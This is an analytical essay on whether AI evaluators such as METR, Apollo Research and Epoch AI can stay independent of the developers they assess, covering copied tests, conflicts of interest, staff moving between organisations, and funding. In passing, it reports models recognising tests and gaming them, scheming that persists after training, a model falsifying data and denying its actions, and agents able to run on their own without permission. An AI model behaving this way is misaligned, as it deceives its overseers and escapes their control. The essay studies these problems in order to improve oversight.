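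Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo found that GPT-5 regularly reasoned about the purpose of its evaluations, and that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, it will probably pass no matter who runs the test. This problem could also arise with tests developers invented themselves, but when developers copy evaluators' methods, it is more likely that nobody has a test the model fails to recognise.

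A developer that knows a test can also train its models to pass it, perhaps without meaning to. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment tests that companies report. In related work, Apollo studied reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. It found that this training, as developers use it, makes models more inclined to do whatever they think the grader rewards. Models might therefore misbehave less visibly without being better aligned. But neither Cotra's argument nor Apollo's finding shows that a developer has trained a model on a particular evaluator's test.

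METR has responded by giving little weight to standard tests of how models tend to behave, or to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. In its Frontier Risk Report, it relied more on real incidents and on what companies' training methods reward. A developer can't easily train a model to pass this kind of assessment. But METR learns about many incidents from the companies, so it depends on them to report honestly.

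### From running tests to judging evidence

METR's list of updates includes five reviews of developers' risk reports, all since October 2025 and all of reports by Anthropic. METR still tests models before their release, but in its November 2025 progress report it announced regular assessments of whole companies, based partly on information it requests from them (METR, 2025). It now considers this a much more promising way to assess the risks of misaligned AI than examining a single model when it is released.

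For example, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. Anthropic's main reason was that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, which Anthropic treated as an early warning for other fields. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to settle the question, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

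The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. The survey's title and wording also suggested it was meant to rule out the danger.

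Five of the 16 survey participants initially gave a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also thought employees might feel more pressure to play down a risk in a conversation than in a survey.

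METR also had a more basic objection, that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. This could happen if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the overall direction.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's original report did not "adequately" support this. METR also had the results of its own tests, and in months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. Its experience of running tests therefore made it a better judge of Anthropic's evidence.

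In May METR published two versions of the review. The first covered the original report, and the second allowed for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. The second version dropped the complaint about the missing answer but kept the verdict. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let METR publish it without redactions.

By August the debate was about the speed of research. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and said its models hadn't reached it. METR then spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

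In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra went further, writing in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that they seemed to have crossed it.

METR had better evidence this time than the survey in the February report. Anthropic gave it test scores for successive models, including three that were stronger than any the public had seen. On AECI, Anthropic's scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR drew a less reassuring conclusion from this data than Anthropic had, so an evaluator can rely on a developer's evidence and still disagree with the developer. But if AECI misrepresents progress, METR's estimate is probably wrong too.

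METR also reported that employees using the strongest internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This is weak evidence by METR's own standards, because in May it had doubted that people could accurately judge how much AI affects their work, partly because of its experiments with software developers.

Readers can't check much of the argument in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep information from other AI developers. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI but couldn't publish most of its reasons. Cotra had warned in September that the science of these risks was too young for outsiders to "verify" or "audit" companies' claims against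 settled methods. Without such methods, people have to trust the evaluator's judgement, which is harder when they can't see the evidence.

### Should one organisation do both?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in a forum post that producing facts and analysing them may be work for different organisations. Testing a model for dangerous abilities and trying to break into a company's computers both produce facts, while reviewing a risk report means deciding what many such facts imply together. Shlegeris thinks these tasks may need very different skills and sees little benefit in having the people who attack a company's security work for the organisation that makes the overall assessment.

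He also expects outsiders to produce only a small part of the relevant facts when the risks are greatest. If he is right, an analyst will mostly work with facts from the developer, even if her own organisation runs tests.

If a developer bases its safety case on METR's time horizon, METR has to judge a measure it invented. An analyst from another organisation would have less reason to defend that measure, an advantage that matters more as developers adopt outside methods.

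METR's May review is some evidence against separating analysis from testing, because METR's own tests helped it reach a conclusion that Anthropic's evidence couldn't support. A separate analyst could have used METR's published results, but might have known less about their weaknesses. Separation also requires two teams of experts, when even one is hard to find. Making sure that someone outside the developer produces facts would be more useful than barring analysts from producing them.

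### When evaluators review their own work

Apollo's research with OpenAI raises a harder problem than copied tests. In 2025 they looked for early signs of scheming in several developers' models and studied whether they could reduce it by training models to reason about written rules against covert behaviour before acting. The training significantly reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it. The models also got better at recognising tests, which made it harder to know how much of the improvement was real.

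Apollo has since published assessments of six more OpenAI models, most recently GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. If OpenAI trains a model with the method and it still schemes, Apollo has to report that a method it helped to study has failed. The two also developed tests together, so OpenAI knows more about how Apollo looks for scheming than it would about an unfamiliar evaluator's methods.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricts such conflicts in financial auditing. An accounting firm that audits a company listed in the United States may not also keep that company's books or design its financial information systems. Otherwise, the firm would have to check its own work, and might miss its own errors or be too embarrassed to admit them.

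Auditors may still tell a client to correct a mistake. METR did something similar when it advised Anthropic to give employees more answer choices in its survey, because Anthropic decides what to change and remains responsible for the report. Helping to develop a training method would be closer to designing the client's accounting system. Apollo's part in the joint research falls somewhere between the two, because Apollo helped to measure whether the method worked but also helped to develop the tests used to measure it.

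Apollo's published summaries don't suggest that it went easy on OpenAI afterwards. It reported in November 2025 that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data or denied its previous actions, and in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex did better than people at tasks that involved sabotaging AI research. Apollo's overall conclusions were more reassuring, but they could be right. The summaries alone can't show whether another evaluator would have been harsher.

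Some conclusions also depend on comparisons. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models, which included other recent OpenAI models. If the same training had hidden a fault in all of OpenAI's models, comparing them with each other would probably not reveal it.

A rule as strict as the one for auditors would make Apollo choose between doing research with OpenAI and assessing OpenAI's models. The public would lose either way, because few organisations know as much about scheming. The public would lose less if another evaluator used tests OpenAI had never seen to check any model trained with a method Apollo had helped develop. Such checks matter more now that Apollo is to assess OpenAI from inside the company.

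In an open letter described by Tom's Guide, some evaluators proposed a narrower rule that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. This would cover paid consulting but perhaps not unpaid joint research, and it would not cover METR's part in promoting Responsible Scaling Policies. METR can credibly report that a developer may have crossed a threshold in its policy, as it did in November, but it is less well placed to judge whether such policies are good enough.

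### Publicity and regulation

Critics also argue that evaluations can help developers more than the public. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written soon after OpenAI released o1, Anton Leicht points out that frightening results can be good advertising. A model that can plan and deceive sounds powerful, which helps a company trying to convince investors that it is close to human-level AI. Developers can encourage such results by deciding which evaluators get access and which findings appear in system cards.

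Leicht thinks the press makes this worse, because a model that deceives people 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that does so 50% of the time. Evaluators who want attention therefore have a reason to look for dramatic abilities and spend less time measuring how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

METR's November findings could have served Anthropic's publicity in this way. They appeared while the company was preparing to list its shares, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and the finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before might appeal to investors. But METR also challenged Anthropic's statement about its own safety threshold, which the company is unlikely to have wanted publicized, so even if the findings were useful to Anthropic, METR may not have been trying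 to please it.

Leicht also worries that people get used to ignoring evaluations. If developers keep releasing models after alarming results and nothing terrible happens, opponents of regulation can say that the evaluators were wrong. He wants evaluations to lead to clear recommendations, from unrestricted release to no release, and to state whether a result concerns the present model or future ones.

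METR's Frontier Risk Report addressed how serious the danger from AI agents inside the four companies was and when it might grow, but not whether the companies should have stopped using them. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without human knowledge or permission, but only on a small scale. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust operations to become substantially more plausible within months.

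Some critics want evaluators to do much less of this work. They argue that charities are giving rich companies free testing and an appearance of oversight, using money and skilled people that could have gone to campaigns for binding laws. They also object that evaluations reverse the burden of proof, because a developer may continue until an outsider shows that its model is dangerous, when they think the developer should have to show that it is safe.

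Defenders of evaluations reply that lawmakers can't easily require tests that nobody knows how to run. If evaluators have already built the tests and the organisations, a law only has to make developers use them. METR has also taken part in policymaking directly. It responded to five US government consultations between 2023 and 2025, including one on compulsory reporting by AI developers, and its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate in September 2026.

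This is a good reply to the claim that evaluators avoid regulation, but it doesn't show that donors' money did more good at METR than it would have in a campaign for new laws. The objection about the burden of proof also remains. METR's work can inform a law that requires developers to prove their models safe, but until such a law exists, Anthropic decides what to do when METR says the company may have crossed its own threshold.

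## What happens to independence when staff move between evaluators and developers?

The hope of a job at a developer may make evaluators' staff more careful in general but more lenient toward the company they want to join. Studies of credit-rating analysts found roughly this pattern, but there is no comparable study of AI evaluators. Leniency toward a future employer could do more harm in AI than in most fields because there are few frontier developers, so the companies that staff might join are largely the ones they assess.

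### Please a future employer or impress it?

Economists use the term "revolving door" for staff moving between organisations and the bodies that check them. Suppose a METR researcher is examining Anthropic's monitoring systems and would like to work at Anthropic someday, perhaps for several times her current pay. She might leave a criticism out of her report to avoid annoying people who could later interview her. But Anthropic also employs people to find faults in its models, and finding a serious one would show that she can do that job. She might therefore look harder than a colleague who plans to stay at METR.

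A list of people who moved between evaluators and developers can't show which effect is stronger. A developer may hire evaluators who already thought well of it. Those who moved would then look lenient, even though none had softened a report to get a job.

A better test would compare how two people judge the same developers. Suppose one evaluator scores Developer A's safeguards 8 out of ten and Developer B's 6, while a second evaluator, who doesn't want to work for either developer, gives both a 6. If the first evaluator then joins Developer A, the extra two points she gave it look suspicious. If she had given both developers an 8, she might just be a generous marker.

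Dates would also help, because a score that rose only when a job became possible is better evidence of bias than one that was always high. The researcher running the test would also need to know what later went wrong at each developer, because the 8 might have been right.

### Evidence from finance

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and their analysts sometimes go to work for companies they have rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia compared analysts' ratings of their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but not those of the other companies they rated, so general leniency can't explain the result.

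Elisabeth Kempf (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Job Rating Game*. She followed the careers of more than 200 analysts at the rating agency Moody's who rated securitised debt, which is backed by a pool of loans such as mortgages. Analysts who later joined investment banks had rated more accurately than colleagues rating similar products at the same time. The exception was a small group of securities that their future employers had underwritten, or arranged to sell to investors.

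The prospect of a better job may also make regulators tougher. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues studied 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Cases had tougher outcomes when the lawyers later joined law firms that defend clients against the SEC. The measures included how much of the investors' losses the SEC recovered and whether it named the chief executive as a defendant. There was some evidence of the opposite pattern among lawyers based in Washington.

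In *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (2004), Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams compared companies that had a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director with companies that did not. Companies with a former partner had larger "abnormal accruals", which are parts of reported profit that neither cash receipts nor normal business conditions explain. Large abnormal accruals can be a sign that managers are adjusting the profit figure. Auditors might trust a former colleague too much, or the former colleague might know what they would fail to check. But companies with complicated accounts may be more likely to hire a former auditor, so the comparison doesn't prove that the hiring caused the larger accruals.

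The two studies of credit analysts conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The analysts Kempf studied were more accurate in most of their work, but not in work involving their future employers, where Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia also found favouritism. The SEC study doesn't test for this favouritism directly, because most of the lawyers went to law firms rather than to the companies they had taken to court. Law firms that defend such companies have good reason to hire lawyers who were hard to beat.

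### Which case is closest to AI evaluation?

A METR researcher who reviews Anthropic and hopes to work there is much like an analyst rating a future employer. She has no equivalent of a law firm, a large employer that pays well for her skills but isn't under examination. A consulting firm or a start-up might come close, but the developers offer the most money and the best access to new models.

Some features of AI evaluation should make favouritism less likely. Developers compete with one another, so an evaluator who writes a harsh report on Anthropic might impress OpenAI. Several people usually work on a METR review, which limits what one of them can leave out unnoticed. A developer's safety team may also want to hire critics, much as the law firms wanted tough lawyers. But the team's manager doesn't always make the final hiring decision, and executives may be less keen to hire critics.

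The auditing study is relevant to people who have already moved. A former evaluator knows which tests her old colleagues run, what they tend to miss and how much evidence will satisfy them. She could use this knowledge to fix problems before the evaluation or to prepare a more convincing report about problems that remain. Her old colleagues may also find it hard to suspect her because she is a friend.

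### Documented moves

People have moved in both directions between evaluators and developers. Beth Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before founding METR. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, previously led teams at both companies, according to Irving's *Why I joined AISI*. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was previously OpenAI's governance lead, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*.

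Staff also move from evaluators to developers. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) listed Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang at the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research. All three later worked at OpenAI. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, another member of OpenAI's alignment team came from the institute's control team.

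| Person | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Beth Barnes | OpenAI | METR |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | UK AI Security Institute |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute |
| Tomek Korbak | UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI |
| Jasmine Wang | UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI |
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research | OpenAI |
| Alignment researcher listed by MATS | UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI |

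The table lists four moves from evaluators to developers and three the other way, but the true numbers are certainly higher. It includes people whose moves are easy to find because they hold senior posts, wrote a well-known paper or appeared in the news. It lists no moves to Anthropic, although Anthropic hires many safety researchers. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and says they include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it doesn't say how many.

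Barnes once listed from memory 30 people at Anthropic with several years' experience of technical safety work. She traced 21 to safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind and nine to universities or non-profits. She expected about two of the 30 entries to be wrong. If her list is typical, developers get most of their experienced safety staff from one another and comparatively few from evaluators.

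METR hires mainly from outside the developers, as far as public information shows. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation for Redwood Research, now appears on METR's list of technical staff. Ajeya Cotra came from the funder Open Philanthropy. Of 14 past and present METR staff covered in a public discussion, only Barnes and METR's president, Chris Painter, had worked for a developer, Painter as a part-time contractor. The person who chose the 14 was looking for people with a long history in AI safety, so the group may not be typical of METR. At least one former METR employee, Sydney Von Arx, left to found another safety group rather than join a developer.

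Even a complete list of moves would miss much of the problem, because a researcher who hopes for a job at OpenAI has the same reason to be lenient whether or not she gets it. The list also wouldn't show whether the people who moved had ever assessed their new employer. Korbak and Wang, for example, worked for an institute that tests OpenAI's models, but that doesn't mean either of them took part in those tests.

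### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, who all worked on safety and had previously worked for evaluators. Their case suggests what can happen when former evaluators stay in close contact with evaluators outside the company.

OpenAI said that the three researchers it fired had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also accused the three of a "significant breach of trust" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

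Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and that it gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

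Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, but that she had once needed the inbox for her work and later couldn't get the IT department to remove her access.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI hasn't published what information the three allegedly mishandled, and there may be legal reasons for that. The researchers have an interest in their own version, and METR declined to comment. Nothing public suggests that any of the three passed information to a former employer. The organisation Korbak named was METR, and he had come from the UK AI Security Institute.

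Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* describes a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership in which the three asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and keep its researchers free to talk to outside ones. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it, and thinks the rules on outside contact will be an important early test.

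The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Evaluators need a developer's employees to explain confusing records and mention problems that no document describes. A former evaluator on the developer's staff is well suited to this because she knows what outsiders need to ask. If she thinks she could lose a job worth more than a million dollars a year for speaking frankly, she may answer only the exact questions she is asked.

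Evaluators who hope to join a developer may draw a similar lesson. They have reason to be thorough if they expect companies to reward fault-finding, but to be careful what they write if they expect companies to punish it. One disputed case can't show which expectation is right, but people considering a job at OpenAI have probably heard of it.

### Making people wait

A cooling-off period prevents a person who changes sides from working on, or for, the other side for a set time. The best-known American example is in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive, chief financial officer or another top accounting officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the new audit begins.

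If a company hires one of its auditors as finance chief too soon, it has to find another audit firm. This gives the company a strong reason to wait, though the law doesn't forbid the auditor to take the job.

The same rule could backfire in AI evaluation. If Anthropic gave a senior job to a METR researcher who had just reviewed it, METR would have to stop reviewing Anthropic for a year, and few other organisations could take over. A developer could get rid of a strict evaluator by hiring one of its staff. Delaying the researcher's move would be safer than disqualifying her old employer.

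OpenAI's protocols for embedded evaluators include "Conflict disclosures & cool off periods", according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI also approves the individual evaluators, and can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This gives the company under assessment a say in which conflicts matter. OpenAI has more reason to object to an evaluator who is about to join Anthropic than to one who hopes to join OpenAI.

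In October 2026, developers also worried that embedded staff could take confidential information to competitors, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One measure under discussion would have barred evaluators from working inside two developers at the same time.

A waiting period designed only to protect secrets could make bias worse. Suppose an evaluator who has assessed OpenAI from the inside is barred from joining its competitors for a year but can join OpenAI at once. The rule makes OpenAI her best immediate prospect, which gives her more reason to please it. To protect her judgement, the waiting period has to cover the company she assessed.

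Disclosure rules can also leave gaps. AEF-1, a voluntary standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, includes a check on evaluators' employment. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) writes that the check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who, midway through an assessment, gets a job offer from the company he is assessing, at four times his salary plus equity. A pending offer is probably the most serious of the three gaps, because the evaluator can still change his report. Requiring him to report the offer and hand the work to a colleague would be a fairly easy way to deal with it.

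### Why waiting costs more at a low-paying evaluator

Some people accept an evaluator's lower pay partly because the experience may lead to a better-paid job. A cooling-off period delays that job, which makes the evaluator's offer less attractive. If a researcher stays with the evaluator and works on something else while she waits, each year of waiting costs her the difference between the two employers' pay.

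Suppose an employee earns $400,000 a year at an evaluator and plans to leave after two years for a developer that would pay her $800,000 a year. She would earn $1.6 million over three years. If she had to wait another year before moving, she would earn $1.2 million. To make up the difference, the evaluator would have to raise her pay by about $133,000 in each of the three years.

The table repeats the calculation for a developer that adds OpenAI's average stock pay to a $400,000 salary, and for an evaluator that matches the developer's $800,000. It excludes tax and changes in share prices.

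| Evaluator's yearly pay | Developer's yearly pay | Cost of waiting a year | Yearly raise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $800,000 | $400,000 | $133,000 |
| $400,000 | $1,900,000 | $1,500,000 | $500,000 |
| $800,000 | $800,000 | $0 | $0 |

An evaluator that paid as much as the developers could therefore adopt a cooling-off period with little effect on hiring. A non-profit such as METR, which can't match the developers' equity, would find it harder to hire if it did the same. Rising share prices can also make the wait more expensive for staff. Someone waiting to join Anthropic in the months before its stock market listing would have missed the steep rise in its shares.

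Not everyone plans to leave, so the average cost would be lower. If only one in four of METR's recruits expected to move to a developer paying $800,000, the expected cost would average $100,000 per recruit. METR might even welcome a rule that deterred people who saw it as a route to a developer job. But it already struggles to find enough skilled staff, and some of those who plan to leave would do several years of good work first.

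A large pay gap also makes the waiting period less effective. If the researcher expects to work for another ten years, moving immediately to the $800,000 job would earn her an extra $4 million. Moving after a one-year wait would still earn her an extra $3.6 million, so she has nearly as much reason to please the developer as she would without the wait. The delay may still help, because a developer can't promise her a job next month in return for a favorable report, and the managers she might have pleased could have left by the time she applies.

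Staff would give up less under a narrower rule that barred them only from companies they had personally assessed. A researcher who had assessed Anthropic could still go straight to Google DeepMind, losing only the difference between her favourite job and the next best one. But the narrower rule would be little help to METR staff who compare several developers, as METR did in its Frontier Risk Report, because it could close most of the best-paid jobs to them at once.

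Evaluators could also recheck the work of people who leave. American law requires credit-rating agencies to do this when an analyst joins a company she recently helped to rate. The agency must check whether the conflict of interest influenced the rating and correct the rating if necessary. Agencies must also report many such moves to the SEC, which makes them public.

A review of this kind wouldn't delay anyone's career, so it wouldn't make working for an evaluator less attractive. It would take up colleagues' time, and it might come after a developer had released a model based on a lenient report. But if evaluators published staff moves along with the review results, economists could begin to test whether people are lenient toward the developers they later join.

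## Can an evaluator be independent if the developer controls its payment and access?

An evaluator can reach honest conclusions about a developer that pays it or gives it access, but it has an incentive to be lenient as long as the developer can end the arrangement. An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that changing who pays and who chooses the evaluator can remove much of that incentive. Dependence on the developer for access is harder to remove because only the developer can grant it. METR takes no cash from developers but says that its need for good relations with them has affected some of its judgements.

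### The profit from next year's audit

Linda DeAngelo explained in *Auditor Independence, "Low Balling", and Disclosure Regulation* (1981) that an auditor might go easy on a client to keep earning fees in later years, even if this year's fee is fixed.

A new auditor has to learn how the client's business works, and the client has to spend time helping her. A rival would have to repeat this process, so the existing auditor can charge slightly more than her costs without losing the client. DeAngelo called this extra income a "quasi-rent". The auditor gets it only while this client keeps hiring her.

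In DeAngelo's model, auditors see this profit coming and compete for it by offering new clients a low first price. Let C be the yearly cost of an audit, K the auditor's cost of learning about a new client, S the client's cost of switching auditors and r the yearly interest rate. After the first year, the auditor can charge a yearly fee of:

C + r(K + S) / (1 + r)

Her fee in the first year is lower than this by S.

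Suppose an AI evaluator spends $2 million a year assessing a developer, plus $600,000 in the first year to learn the developer's systems. Switching evaluators would cost the developer $500,000, and the interest rate is 10%. The evaluator charges $1.6 million in the first year, which is $1 million less than its costs, and $2.1 million a year after that. It recovers the loss slowly, through $100,000 of profit in each later year. If the developer drops it over a harsh first report, the evaluator never gets the $1 million back.

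DeAngelo thought that future profit, rather than the low initial fee itself, could make an auditor lenient. By the time an auditor writes her report, the money she lost by charging so little is gone whatever she decides.

In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), DeAngelo added that an auditor's other clients give it a reason not to be lenient with any one of them. If people find out that the auditor hid one client's problems, it may lose the rest. A firm with a thousand clients therefore has a lot to lose by being lenient and little to lose by upsetting a single client. An evaluator that works for only four or five frontier developers has far fewer other clients to lose if it is lenient, and losing any one of them would hurt it much more.

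An evaluator may be lenient with a client even if that client provides little of its revenue. The energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and Andersen still approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. The partners who handled Enron depended on it far more than the firm did. Anthropic expects to invest $200 million a year in its joint work with Accenture, about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the people at Faculty, Accenture's AI business, who work on Anthropic's models could depend on Anthropic far more than Accenture does.

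Large fees don't always make auditors lenient. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam, 2002) studied American companies in financial trouble and found no sign that auditors who earned more from a company were less likely to warn that it might not survive. It suggested that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation kept auditors honest. AI evaluators also have reputations to protect, but they probably have less reason to fear lawsuits, because investors don't rely on their reports as they do on audited accounts.

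### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company pays the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain factories there had to hire an outside auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee, which was often too low to cover proper measurements. This suggests many factories were paying for a favourable report.

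Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new system for two years. The other factories went on hiring auditors as before.

The new system changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting factories choose them. A central pool paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of an honest audit and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges revisited some factories and repeated the auditors' measurements (a "back-check"). In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks.

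Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, a pattern that poor measurement alone would be unlikely to produce.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more truthful where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

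Factories in the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest change compared with the differences between factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. They had good reason to, since the regulator could close heavy polluters and was now more likely to identify them.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Auditors may have become more honest because the factory no longer paid them, because it couldn't choose them, because they expected someone to check their work, or because they could afford to do the audits properly. The results therefore don't show that a central fund alone would have the same effect.

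Copying the whole system for AI would be difficult. The college teams could measure smoke from the same chimney a few weeks later. A second evaluator can repeat a test on a public model. But to check METR's conclusions about Anthropic, it would need the same internal records, and Anthropic decides who sees them. Random assignment also requires many evaluators with similar skills, but very few organisations know how to test for scheming.

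The law also required the factories in Gujarat to let an auditor in. A central fund could pay AI evaluators without giving a developer any say over the fee, but the developer could still refuse them access.

### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark that tests AI models on very hard mathematics problems. Epoch kept most of the problems private so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers. It didn't mention that OpenAI had paid for the work.

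On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. At the same time, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. In January 2025 a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

Tamay Besiroglu, a leader of Epoch, replied that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions and had verbally agreed not to train on them.

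Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI would not get the solutions to 50 of them, the holdout set. If a model did much better on the other 250 than on the holdout set, people could suspect that it had seen the answers.

A holdout set of 50 problems can detect only large differences. A model that solves 25% of such problems on average could easily score anywhere from about 13% to 37% on the set by chance, so the check would probably not detect training on a few of the answers.

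In April 2025, Epoch ran its own test of the public version of o3 on FrontierMath, and the model solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI's December result came from a different version of o3, an earlier set of problems and probably more computing power, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But outsiders still had to consider the possibility, and that was a problem in itself. They had trusted FrontierMath partly because they thought no developer had the answers.

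Epoch AI now promises to disclose research sponsorship and agreements that give companies access to data. Epoch's *Funders* lists two more projects with OpenAI in 2026: an audit of FrontierMath's data and a tool for checking answers to a set of open problems. It also says Epoch prefers partners who give it full editorial independence in anything it can publish.

These are improvements, but the list gives no amounts for work with companies and may omit projects worth less than $30,000. Readers can see that Coefficient Giving donated about $22.7 million in October 2026, but can't compare this with what OpenAI pays. Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, so it can gain when the industry does well even if no developer pays it.

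### When the evaluator works for free

METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. But it used OpenAI's models to analyse the records at OpenAI's expense, and estimated that this usage would have cost about $400,000 at public prices.

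DeAngelo's argument applies to access as well as fees. If six METR employees on $400,000 each spend three months learning Anthropic's systems, METR has invested $600,000 in salaries. Most of that would be wasted if Anthropic then asked them to leave. METR would also be unable to do some of the work its donors fund, because it can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

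METR has been unusually open about how this affects its work. Under earlier agreements, it had to submit certain reports to companies for approval, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could not block its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The four companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies still had a lot of control. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the project without METR telling anyone. Suppose ten developers join such a project and the two with the most serious faults leave. METR would publish a report on eight fairly safe companies, and readers, not knowing that anyone had left, might think the whole industry was in good shape.

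Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting details that supported METR's main claims were removed without a note.

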